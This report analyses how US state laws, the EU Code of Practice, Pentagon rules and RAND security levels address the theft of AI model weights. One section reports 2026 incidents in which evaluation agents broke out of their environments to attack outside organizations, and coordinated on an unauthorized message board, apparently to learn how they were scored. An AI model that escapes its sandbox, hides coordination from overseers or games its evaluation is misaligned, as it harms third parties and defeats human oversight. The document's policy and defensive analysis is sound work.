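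CMMC's rule on significant changes would fit such a company badly. If every new cluster required another full assessment, the developer might be under assessment almost constantly, or it might argue that new clusters are not significant changes. A delta assessment before the weights move to a new cluster would be more practical. It would have to come before the move, because waiting six months could leave the new model unexamined for its entire time as the company's best.

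Even frequent checks can leave time for theft, which matters more for weights than for most secrets because a thief needs only one complete copy. Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If an automated check runs every three days, a failure that occurs at a random time stays open for a day and a half on average, long enough to copy the weights about 16 times. Shorter intervals give a thief fewer opportunities, but a developer also needs alarms that work within minutes and someone on duty with the authority to cut the connection.

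## What must AI developers do about weight security now, and who checks?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish how they protect their model weights. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of protection. The European Union requires protection, but only at an "adequate" level. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its audits do not begin until 2028.

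### Describing your own security

The three state laws share much of their wording. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

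California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It lists ten topics for the framework, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The practices have to address both copying and tampering, whether by the developer's own staff or by outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably refers to weights that the developer hasn't published, so a closed model that millions of people use would still count. But a developer could argue that the word covers only models it hasn't launched yet, which would leave out its most widely used ones.

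The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but lets the developer decide the substance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A framework could cite NIST SP 800-171, RAND's security levels or no security standard.

Two imaginary frameworks, one vague and one specific, would probably both satisfy California. In the first, the company says that it restricts access to its weights, encrypts them and monitors for suspicious transfers. In the second, the company says that it aims to stop organized criminals but not a major intelligence service, that no more than 40 employees can read the weights, that two people must approve every copy, and that an outside firm tried to steal the weights in March and failed. Only the second identifies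 the attackers the company has in mind, gives its evidence, and contains claims that someone could prove wrong.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a little more. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, says the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics. The first imaginary framework might not meet that requirement, though nobody will know how much detail is enough until the state enforces the law. Developers may well publish one framework for every state, in which case readers elsewhere would also benefit from the added detail.

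Both states let a developer black out parts of the framework to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires the developer to send the full text to the state, so a California official who wants to know how a company guards its weights starts with the same redacted document as the public.

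New York could change this without a new law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and specifically allows it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The office could presumably ask for an unredacted security chapter in confidence. Its power to set a minimum level of security is less clear, because the extra powers in the act concern reporting and publication. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill from May 2026, would require minimum standards for the frameworks.

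Developers must also publish a report with each new model, but neither law requires the report to cover weight security. It must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the role of any outside evaluators, and "other steps" taken under the framework. Those other steps might include security.

A developer can also lower its own standard without anyone's approval. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The imaginary company with 40 authorized employees could legally raise the limit to 400, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

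### What a false answer costs

The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation. If the company that promised a limit of 40 employees had given 300 people access, the state could act on either ground, so a specific promise has some legal force once the company publishes it.

A vague promise carries much less legal risk than a specific one, because it would be hard to prove that a company did not "restrict access" to its weights. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer the first imaginary framework, and New York's requirement for detail is the main reason to choose the second.

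California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and allows only the attorney general to sue. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. By contrast, the defense contractor LOGZONE settled claims over its false security score for about three-quarters of what the Navy had paid it.

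The state laws are stricter than the False Claims Act in one respect. The Act requires at least recklessness, but a merely careless false statement could lead to a penalty under the state laws, because they excuse a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published its 40-employee limit without checking the access list might struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

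But someone has to discover the false statement. MORSECORP's head of security sued as a private individual. The New York and Illinois laws create no right to do that, and New York's has no whistleblower provisions, Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Illinois protects employees who report violations, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of "critical safety incidents". The law's definition of such an incident leaves it unclear whether an engineer who guards the weights qualifies.

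### Thefts that nobody has to report

New York and Illinois give AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline defense contractors have for cyber incidents. But a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

A foreign intelligence service could copy a developer's best model and run it secretly for years without triggering that part of the definition. The developer would have to report the theft only if it later led to deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, and by then the developer might not be able to trace the harm to the stolen copy.

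The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was stricter. It required developers to report the unauthorized disclosure of a model's weights as an event that raised the risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and she signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text added the condition about death or injury.

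Lawmakers could have kept trivial incidents, such as misdirected files, out of reports to the state without so narrow a definition. They could have limited the reporting duty to confirmed copies of a complete set of weights, which should be rare. Under the current definition, the annual incident summaries that New York will publish from 2028 and Illinois from 2029 may omit thefts, and nobody will be able to use them to judge whether developers' security is improving.

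California's deadline is also longer. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

### Europe's "adequate" security

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, to secure their models and not just describe their security. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. In the European Commission's published text, signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure. The aim is to prevent unauthorized release, access or theft throughout a model's life, and the measures also cover physical security and insider threats, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

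The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) partly specifies what "adequate" means. Its signatories recognize that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced conclusively rules out the risk. That standard is much more demanding if "state of the art" means the best security that experts know how to build, rather than the best that any AI developer has. The best that any developer has may still fall short against a capable state, since security reviews reportedly gave Anthropic and OpenAI middling ratings on RAND's scale.

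The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies don't have to sign the Code and may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. But signing has a legal advantage. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act. FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy is similar but follows an outside assessment.

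The regulator can get more detail than the public. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, including "high-level descriptions" of their security measures, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reads the Code as requiring the framework to describe how the company will meet its security commitment. A developer could use much the same security section for regulators in the EU and California.

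Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from developers, demand access to their models and order recalls. If a developer gives a vague summary, the Commission can ask how many employees can copy the weights, who last tested the controls and what the testers found. The answers would still come from the developer, so this is more detailed self-reporting rather than inspection. But a company that might lose the right to sell a model in Europe has more reason to answer carefully than one facing a $1 million fine.

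### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 copies California's ten topics and adds the independent audit. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes "are actually operating as intended".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which requires the developer to follow its own framework and requires that framework to cover weight security. The audit therefore includes weight security, but it only checks whether the developer has done what its framework promises.

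For the company that promised a 40-employee limit, the auditor could count the accounts with access and look for copies that only one person approved. These checks are useful and resemble those a CMMC assessor makes. But if a developer hasn't promised in its framework to withstand a foreign intelligence service, the auditor has no grounds to report a violation even if such a service could easily steal the weights. The auditor may recommend improvements, but under the law those recommendations concern how well the developer ensures compliance, not how ambitious its framework is.

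An Illinois auditor checks a developer against whatever the developer itself wrote, whereas a CMMC assessor applies a standard that the contractor did not write. The Illinois approach has the advantage that a developer can promise protections that no general standard yet contains and have someone confirm them. But it also gives developers more reason to be vague, because an auditor can more easily show that a specific promise was broken.

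The rules for auditors are thinner than CMMC's:

- The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. The law doesn't mention computer security. A team that is good at testing whether a model helps people build weapons may know little about protecting a data center.
- The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but an auditor may still want to be hired again next year.
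- No body accredits the auditors or rechecks their work. A developer could hire a lenient firm, and Illinois has no equivalent of The Cyber AB or DIBCAC to notice.

The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted framework. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. This is a sensible precaution, but it could slow the auditor down, and a developer could use it to make the auditor's work harder.

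Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A company therefore can't commission an audit and then withhold a bad result, as MORSECORP did with its consultant's score. But it can redact the findings that bear on its cybersecurity, which matter most here. Even the copy that officials can request is redacted. However, another part of the act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have thought that officials might see one.

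The report states whether the developer has "substantially complied". A developer that fails can keep training and selling models, although the attorney general may seek a penalty. The Illinois system is therefore closer to FedRAMP 20x, in which providers disclose their security measures and have those disclosures checked, than to CMMC, which contractors must pass to win certain defense contracts.

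### Registered auditors and voluntary promises

New York also considered requiring an audit, but the final RAISE Act left it out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California has started by regulating auditors and does not yet require anyone to hire one.

Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove these organizations, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentations and lapses in their own cybersecurity. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to use one. A developer might still want to, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused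 harm can treat an audit under a recognized standard as relevant evidence.

The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a client during the audit or have interests likely to impair their judgment, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client. The final digest mentions only the period of the audit, so an auditor could give a client a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ended, unless the general rule on conflicts prevented it.

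These bills could matter for weight security if developers choose to have it examined. A covered audit looks at the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and SB 53 requires a company to follow the security practices in its framework. As in Illinois, the auditor would only be checking whether the developer kept its own promises. California's list could also help in Illinois, where developers currently have no official way to tell a competent auditor from a poor one.

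At the federal level, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because it has no legal force, it can't require a company to let the auditor examine weight security or to publish the auditor's findings.

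Unlike CMMC, none of the three state laws requires a senior official to sign an annual statement of compliance. The table shows what each measure requires a developer to disclose, who vouches for it, and who checks.

| Measure | Disclosure about weight security | Attestation | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Published description, with redactions | No official signs, but false statements carry a penalty | None |
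| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Published description "in detail", with redactions | Same as California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2028) | Published description, with redactions | Same as California; the lead auditor signs the audit | Yearly, against the developer's own framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Published summary | Companies commit by signing the Code | The Commission can demand information and access |
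| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | None | Auditors sign their reports | Voluntary |
| White House accord | No enforceable duty | Companies signed the accord | Promised, but unenforceable |

### When developers' own agents broke out

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got into other organizations' computers. No one stole any weights, but the incidents show how far outsiders can rely on a developer to report its own failures, because they tested whether developers notice unauthorized traffic leaving their systems and how soon they tell anyone.

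Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A reporting deadline would not have helped in those four days, because the state laws count the deadline from when the developer learns of the incident.

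METR, an outside reviewer, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. The report came six weeks after the attack, and no law required OpenAI to commission it.

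On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came at least three months after the first of these evaluations. Both companies published facts that embarrassed them, which supports self-reporting, but its weakness was that neither could report a breach until it noticed one.

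The new state laws might not have required either report. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, a break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe must be reported only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. There is an exception for deception during an evaluation designed to produce it, and lawyers could dispute whether a test of hacking skills is such an evaluation.

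The incidents have affected the politics of auditing. The day after California's two bills became law, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) commented that policymakers increasingly don't want companies to evaluate themselves if their own agents can surprise them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". She may be right about new bills, but the first audits required by the laws passed so far are due in 2028.

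OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents. A company that slow to notice hostile traffic might also miss someone copying its weights, which can take only hours. But a developer may monitor the servers that hold its weights much more closely than a test environment. An auditor could check how closely, though in Illinois only if the developer had committed in its framework to monitoring those servers.

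## How does US defense law extend CMMC to AI?

The state laws let AI developers choose their own level of security, but Congress has told the Pentagon to set the level for companies that supply it with AI. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defense policy law, requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys and, where feasible, to build them onto CMMC. The act became law on 18 December 2025, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any of these rules.

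### What the law requires

According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary of defense must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI. The secretary must then require contractors to follow it, either by amending DFARS (the Pentagon's purchasing rules) or by "other similar action".

The biggest change from CMMC is what the rules protect. CMMC protects CUI and federal contract information, and a developer's model weights are normally neither. An AI company could therefore pass a Level 2 assessment of the network that holds its Pentagon documents without anyone examining the servers that hold its weights.

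Section 1513 covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires, along with the components used to develop and run it. The definition lists source code, model weights, training data, the system's methods and algorithms, and the software for evaluating whether it is trustworthy. The duty applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. A cloud provider that stores the weights would be covered even if it had no part in training the model.

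The framework has to deal with several risks:

- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data
- tampering by an adversary
- supply chain problems, such as counterfeit parts or "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants misleading material in the training data
- insider threats and poor training in the Pentagon's own workforce

It must also cover continuous monitoring and the reporting of incidents.

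The item on insiders mentions only the Pentagon's workforce. This gap is odd, because an engineer at the developer could copy the weights much more easily than an officer who sends the model questions. The Pentagon could still write rules for contractors' staff under the item on theft, but Congress did not specifically ask for them.

The law calls for stronger protection than CMMC provides. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. For the most capable AI systems, the Pentagon must design its requirements to counter highly capable attackers. The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government computers that handle intelligence, weapons and classified work. CMMC has no such tier, since even its highest level, Level 3, protects unclassified information.

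Congress also gave the Pentagon reasons to hold back, requiring it to tailor the rules narrowly to each company's tasks and weigh their security benefits against the risk of slowing AI development. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suspect that the department will favor speed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 declared that "speed wins". But the law also requires the Pentagon to consider America's technological leadership, which can count in favor of security, because a developer that moves quickly can still lose its lead if its model weights are stolen.

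### Does it reach the training cluster?

Suppose a developer trains a model for the general market and later sells the Pentagon access to it. The developer would have to follow the framework on those of its servers that run the model for the Pentagon. But the same weights are also on the servers for its commercial customers, and perhaps on its training cluster, and a thief could steal them from any of these places.

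The definition of covered technology suggests that the Pentagon could regulate every copy of a model's weights. It includes the weights without limiting them to the copy the Pentagon uses. It also includes training data and methods, which would make little sense if only that copy mattered. The required level of security also depends on how much harm a theft would do, and that harm is the same whichever server the weights are stolen from.

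The developer could reasonably argue for a narrower duty. It trained the model before it had the contract, and the law covers companies for what they do "under" an agreement with the Pentagon. The framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI, which is narrower than protecting the country from a stolen model. The wider reading fits the definition better, but the answer will depend on a contract clause that the Pentagon has not yet published. There would be much less doubt if the Pentagon paid for the training, because the developer would then be developing the system under the contract.

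Even under the wider reading, the rules don't cover models the Pentagon hasn't acquired. The developer's next model, which may be its most valuable secret, would stay outside the rules until the Pentagon bought it. Its better weights could sit on the same cluster as last year's, which the rules do cover. The developer might well protect both models in the same way, but the Pentagon could require this only for the older one.

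Section 1513 imposes no duty on a second developer that has an equally capable model but no Pentagon agreement. Section 6601 of the same act requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by hostile states, Lawfare reports. The second developer may find the guidance useful, but guidance alone doesn't bind it.

A developer's model could still reach the Pentagon inside another company's product. That company would hold the Pentagon agreement, and the developer would have a contract only with the company. In its commentary *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the new requirements to extend deep into the supply chain, as CMMC's do. Section 1513 does not mention subcontractors, so the Pentagon would have to extend the requirements to them in the contract clause.

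### Deadlines for reports, none for rules

A companion provision, Section 1512, deals with the Pentagon's own AI security. It requires a department-wide policy on threats such as tampering and "model extraction", in which an attacker reconstructs a model by questioning it, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes the instruction to extend existing security frameworks to Section 1512, but in the enacted text it is in Section 1513.)

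| What the Pentagon must do | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a policy for its own AI security | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on its own AI security practices | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Finish the contractor framework | 1513 | None |
| Require contractors to follow it | 1513 | None |

Only the two steps that would bind AI developers have no deadline. Congress instead asked for an implementation plan with its own timelines, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes.

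No public account seems to confirm that the Pentagon delivered the June update. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published after the deadline, refers to the report as something the department will produce. The update goes to the defense committees and the law doesn't require its publication, so the lack of confirmation doesn't prove that the Pentagon was late. But developers still can't see what they should prepare for.

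The Pentagon has some rules to build on. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 lets its software teams use only AI tools that meet the department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide when they develop proprietary software. Suppliers of those tools must let officials audit how teams use them, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These audits don't check how suppliers guard their model weights.

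### Extending a program that is on hold

When Congress passed Section 1513, CMMC's outside assessments were due to begin in less than a year. Freshfields predicted that the Pentagon was unlikely to abandon CMMC and would extend it to AI. The Pentagon has kept CMMC, but since July 2026 the program has relied on self-assessment.

An AI rule added to CMMC now would probably also have the developer score its own protection of the weights and one of its senior officials affirm the result. This could satisfy Section 1513, which requires contractors to follow good security practices but does not require an outside check. The suspension also removed Level 3, the natural starting point for the strictest tier.

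The Pentagon could still arrange outside checks. It has to build on CMMC only "to the maximum extent feasible", and the July memo on the suspension let contracting officers add other security protections that the law allows. The Pentagon could also use a separate clause to send DIBCAC to AI developers with large defense contracts. There are few enough of these developers for DIBCAC's small team to visit, although the assessors might need to learn a lot about AI systems.

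The department may prefer to wait, because officials have little reason to attach AI rules to a program they may soon rewrite. Congress already had doubts about CMMC's burden when it drafted the AI provision. The Senate committee's 2025 bill, which proposed the AI framework, also ordered a report on how small businesses were complying with CMMC (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*).

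### Proposals for 2027

Congress could use the next defense act to set a deadline or require outside assessments. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiators were still working on a joint text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

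The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an early draft containing a subcommittee's proposals from May, listed no amendment to the AI security provision. Its "Sec. 1513" concerns autonomous weapons and other AI systems that influence the use of force. The final act could still differ.

Other proposals address the lack of rules on contractors' insiders. For example, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House bill, would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on espionage and insider threats.

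Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a stronger proposal, S. 5601, on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a developer that has. With every bid, these companies would report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights. They would recertify this information at least every 90 days, while CMMC requires only a yearly affirmation.

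They would also have to report known or suspected thefts, within 72 hours if the incident posed an acute national security risk. An earlier bill from Senator Gillibrand, introduced in June, would have applied the 72-hour deadline specifically to thefts of weights, according to her office. Either bill would improve on the state laws, which don't require a developer to report a theft unless it leads to injury or catastrophe. But S. 5601 is mainly a disclosure bill. According to The Vanguard USA, a company would report its security measures but wouldn't have to reach a set level or let an outsider check them.

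### Are contracts a good lever?

The federal government has few other ways to make developers protect their model weights. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 rejected a licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. However, the Pentagon can still set terms that companies must accept to win its contracts.

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, MeriTalk reported. Google reportedly spent about that much training Gemini Ultra. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX.

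The benefits could also spread beyond defense, because a developer may use the same weights for the Pentagon and its other customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbied for Section 1513, argues that the requirements give vendors a market incentive to build in security from the start. Crowell & Moring thinks the requirements may become a standard for the wider industry. The benefits would spread less if developers built separate government versions and secured only those, as some cloud companies did under FedRAMP.

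The Pentagon has shown that it can put conditions on AI into contracts. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Pentagon issued contract templates for this 15 months later, on 20 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that compliance is a material term of the contract and that suppliers get 15 business days to respond to a notice that their model may have broken the rules. A clause on weight security would be technically harder to write, but it would use the same legal mechanism.

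Such a clause could also make a developer liable under the False Claims Act if it lied about its security. In November 2026, the defense contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations about their cybersecurity, although the government had not identified a breach, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). By comparison, the maximum penalty for a first violation of the state AI laws is $1 million.

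However, a developer can avoid the clause by turning down the work, and the government can drive a developer away. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements during a dispute over limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic is also challenging in court the department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). A developer that lost all its Pentagon agreements would escape any duty under Section 1513, but foreign spies would want its weights just as much.

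The Pentagon also wants advanced models urgently, so it can't easily threaten to refuse them. Basumallik and colleagues report that the same memorandum gave it 120 days to revise its buying process so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Developers might also share less with the government if contracts became more intrusive. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's alert, warns that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models under a House proposal for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

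CMMC's slow rollout is also a discouraging precedent. The current version reached contracts almost six years after the defense act for fiscal year 2020 began the program. At that pace, the first binding requirement under Section 1513 would come in late 2031.

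## Would CMMC and FedRAMP controls stop the theft of model weights?

CMMC and FedRAMP controls would make model weights harder to steal, but they probably wouldn't stop a determined foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, includes both programs' standards as a few items on a much longer list of defenses. At least one of the other defenses, a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions, is in SP 800-53, the NIST catalog behind both programs, but neither program requires it.

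### Which attackers the standards are for

SP 800-171, the basis of CMMC Level 2, lists good practices for keeping CUI confidential but doesn't specify which attackers a contractor's network should withstand. FedRAMP High covers services whose failure would do agencies great harm, but the rating doesn't mean that a service could keep out a spy agency. NIST wrote SP 800-172, the source of CMMC Level 3's extra requirements, with skilled and persistent attackers in mind.

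RAND defines its five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker a system should be able to withstand. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures that the experts RAND consulted thought a system would need.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds | Place of CMMC and FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs | None |
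| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, restricted software for using the weights | SP 800-171 now, CMMC Level 3 later |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security | FedRAMP High |
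| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers | Neither; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

SL3 has about 40 measures of its own, and following SP 800-171 is only one of them. A developer that passed a CMMC Level 2 assessment and did nothing else would therefore fall well short of SL3. FedRAMP High is also only one of many measures at SL4.

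CMMC Level 3 is listed at SL3, among the defenses against criminals and insiders, although NIST wrote the level's extra requirements for attackers who seem closer to those in SL4. The lower placement is defensible because those requirements are meant to protect a whole company network rather than one extremely valuable set of files.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The benchmarks are therefore a guide to expert opinion, and meeting one doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep out the attackers that level is meant to stop.

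RAND sorted the 38 attack methods it studied into nine classes: running malicious code, stealing logins, breaking the system that checks logins, finding a poorly protected copy, attacking through the AI software or the model itself, eavesdropping or crossing into isolated networks, getting physical access, compromising a supplier, and recruiting or coercing staff. Strength against one class does not make up for weakness against another, so a developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

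Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that has kept criminals out for years therefore can't infer much from that about how it would do against a state. RAND also warned that the public record understates the danger, because many state operations never become public.

RAND's main advice was to gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, and require those people to use software that prevents them from copying the files. It also recommended independent layers of defense, a program against insider threats, and expert teams that try to break in. Developers should start early on the slowest measures, since some SL5 measures could take years.

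### Standards written for weights

In 2024 RAND said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an assessor couldn't simply have used them as a checklist. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned the benchmarks for that level into 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND thinks developers could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

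A longer list of controls would not necessarily be stronger. NIST's baseline for High-impact systems has 370 controls, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an unofficial guide to the catalog. RAND's list is shorter, but RAND chose its controls to stop particular attackers from stealing weights.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data center operators and government specialists, has begun writing a standard for the highest level. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. The attackers could spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

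The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as secure buildings, special hardware and staff vetting. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with the caveat that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The full standard will build on Impact Level 6, a Pentagon standard that incorporates FedRAMP High, so SL5 would build partly on FedRAMP High and add a great deal to it.

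Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The task force is also unsure that a private company can screen its staff well enough without government involvement.

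NIST is moving more slowly on its own standards for AI. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series of "overlays", documents that adapt SP 800-53's controls to a particular kind of system. In January 2026 it published an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications rather than writing text. In the outline, NIST assumes that an organization has already adopted SP 800-53's Moderate baseline (NIST, 2026).

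NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* shows that the most important overlay for weights, which covers security controls for AI developers, was still only a proposed use case in October 2026. (NIST renamed the project that month because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) An assessor who wanted a government standard for weight security would have to wait, but RAND's controls for SL3 already exist.

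### How weights differ from documents

Model weights are easier to protect than a contractor's drawings in one respect. Nobody has to read the weights to use the model, so a developer can let researchers and customers use it through software that never hands over the files. A contractor can't do the same with a drawing, because a machine shop's engineers have to read it to make the part.

Model weights are in one way harder to protect than a defense contractor's drawings. The contractor can keep a drawing encrypted until someone opens it, but a developer has to keep the weights loaded on many machines while the model is running. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and copies that other organizations run on their own premises. Each may have its own staff and computers, and a thief needs to get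 into only one.

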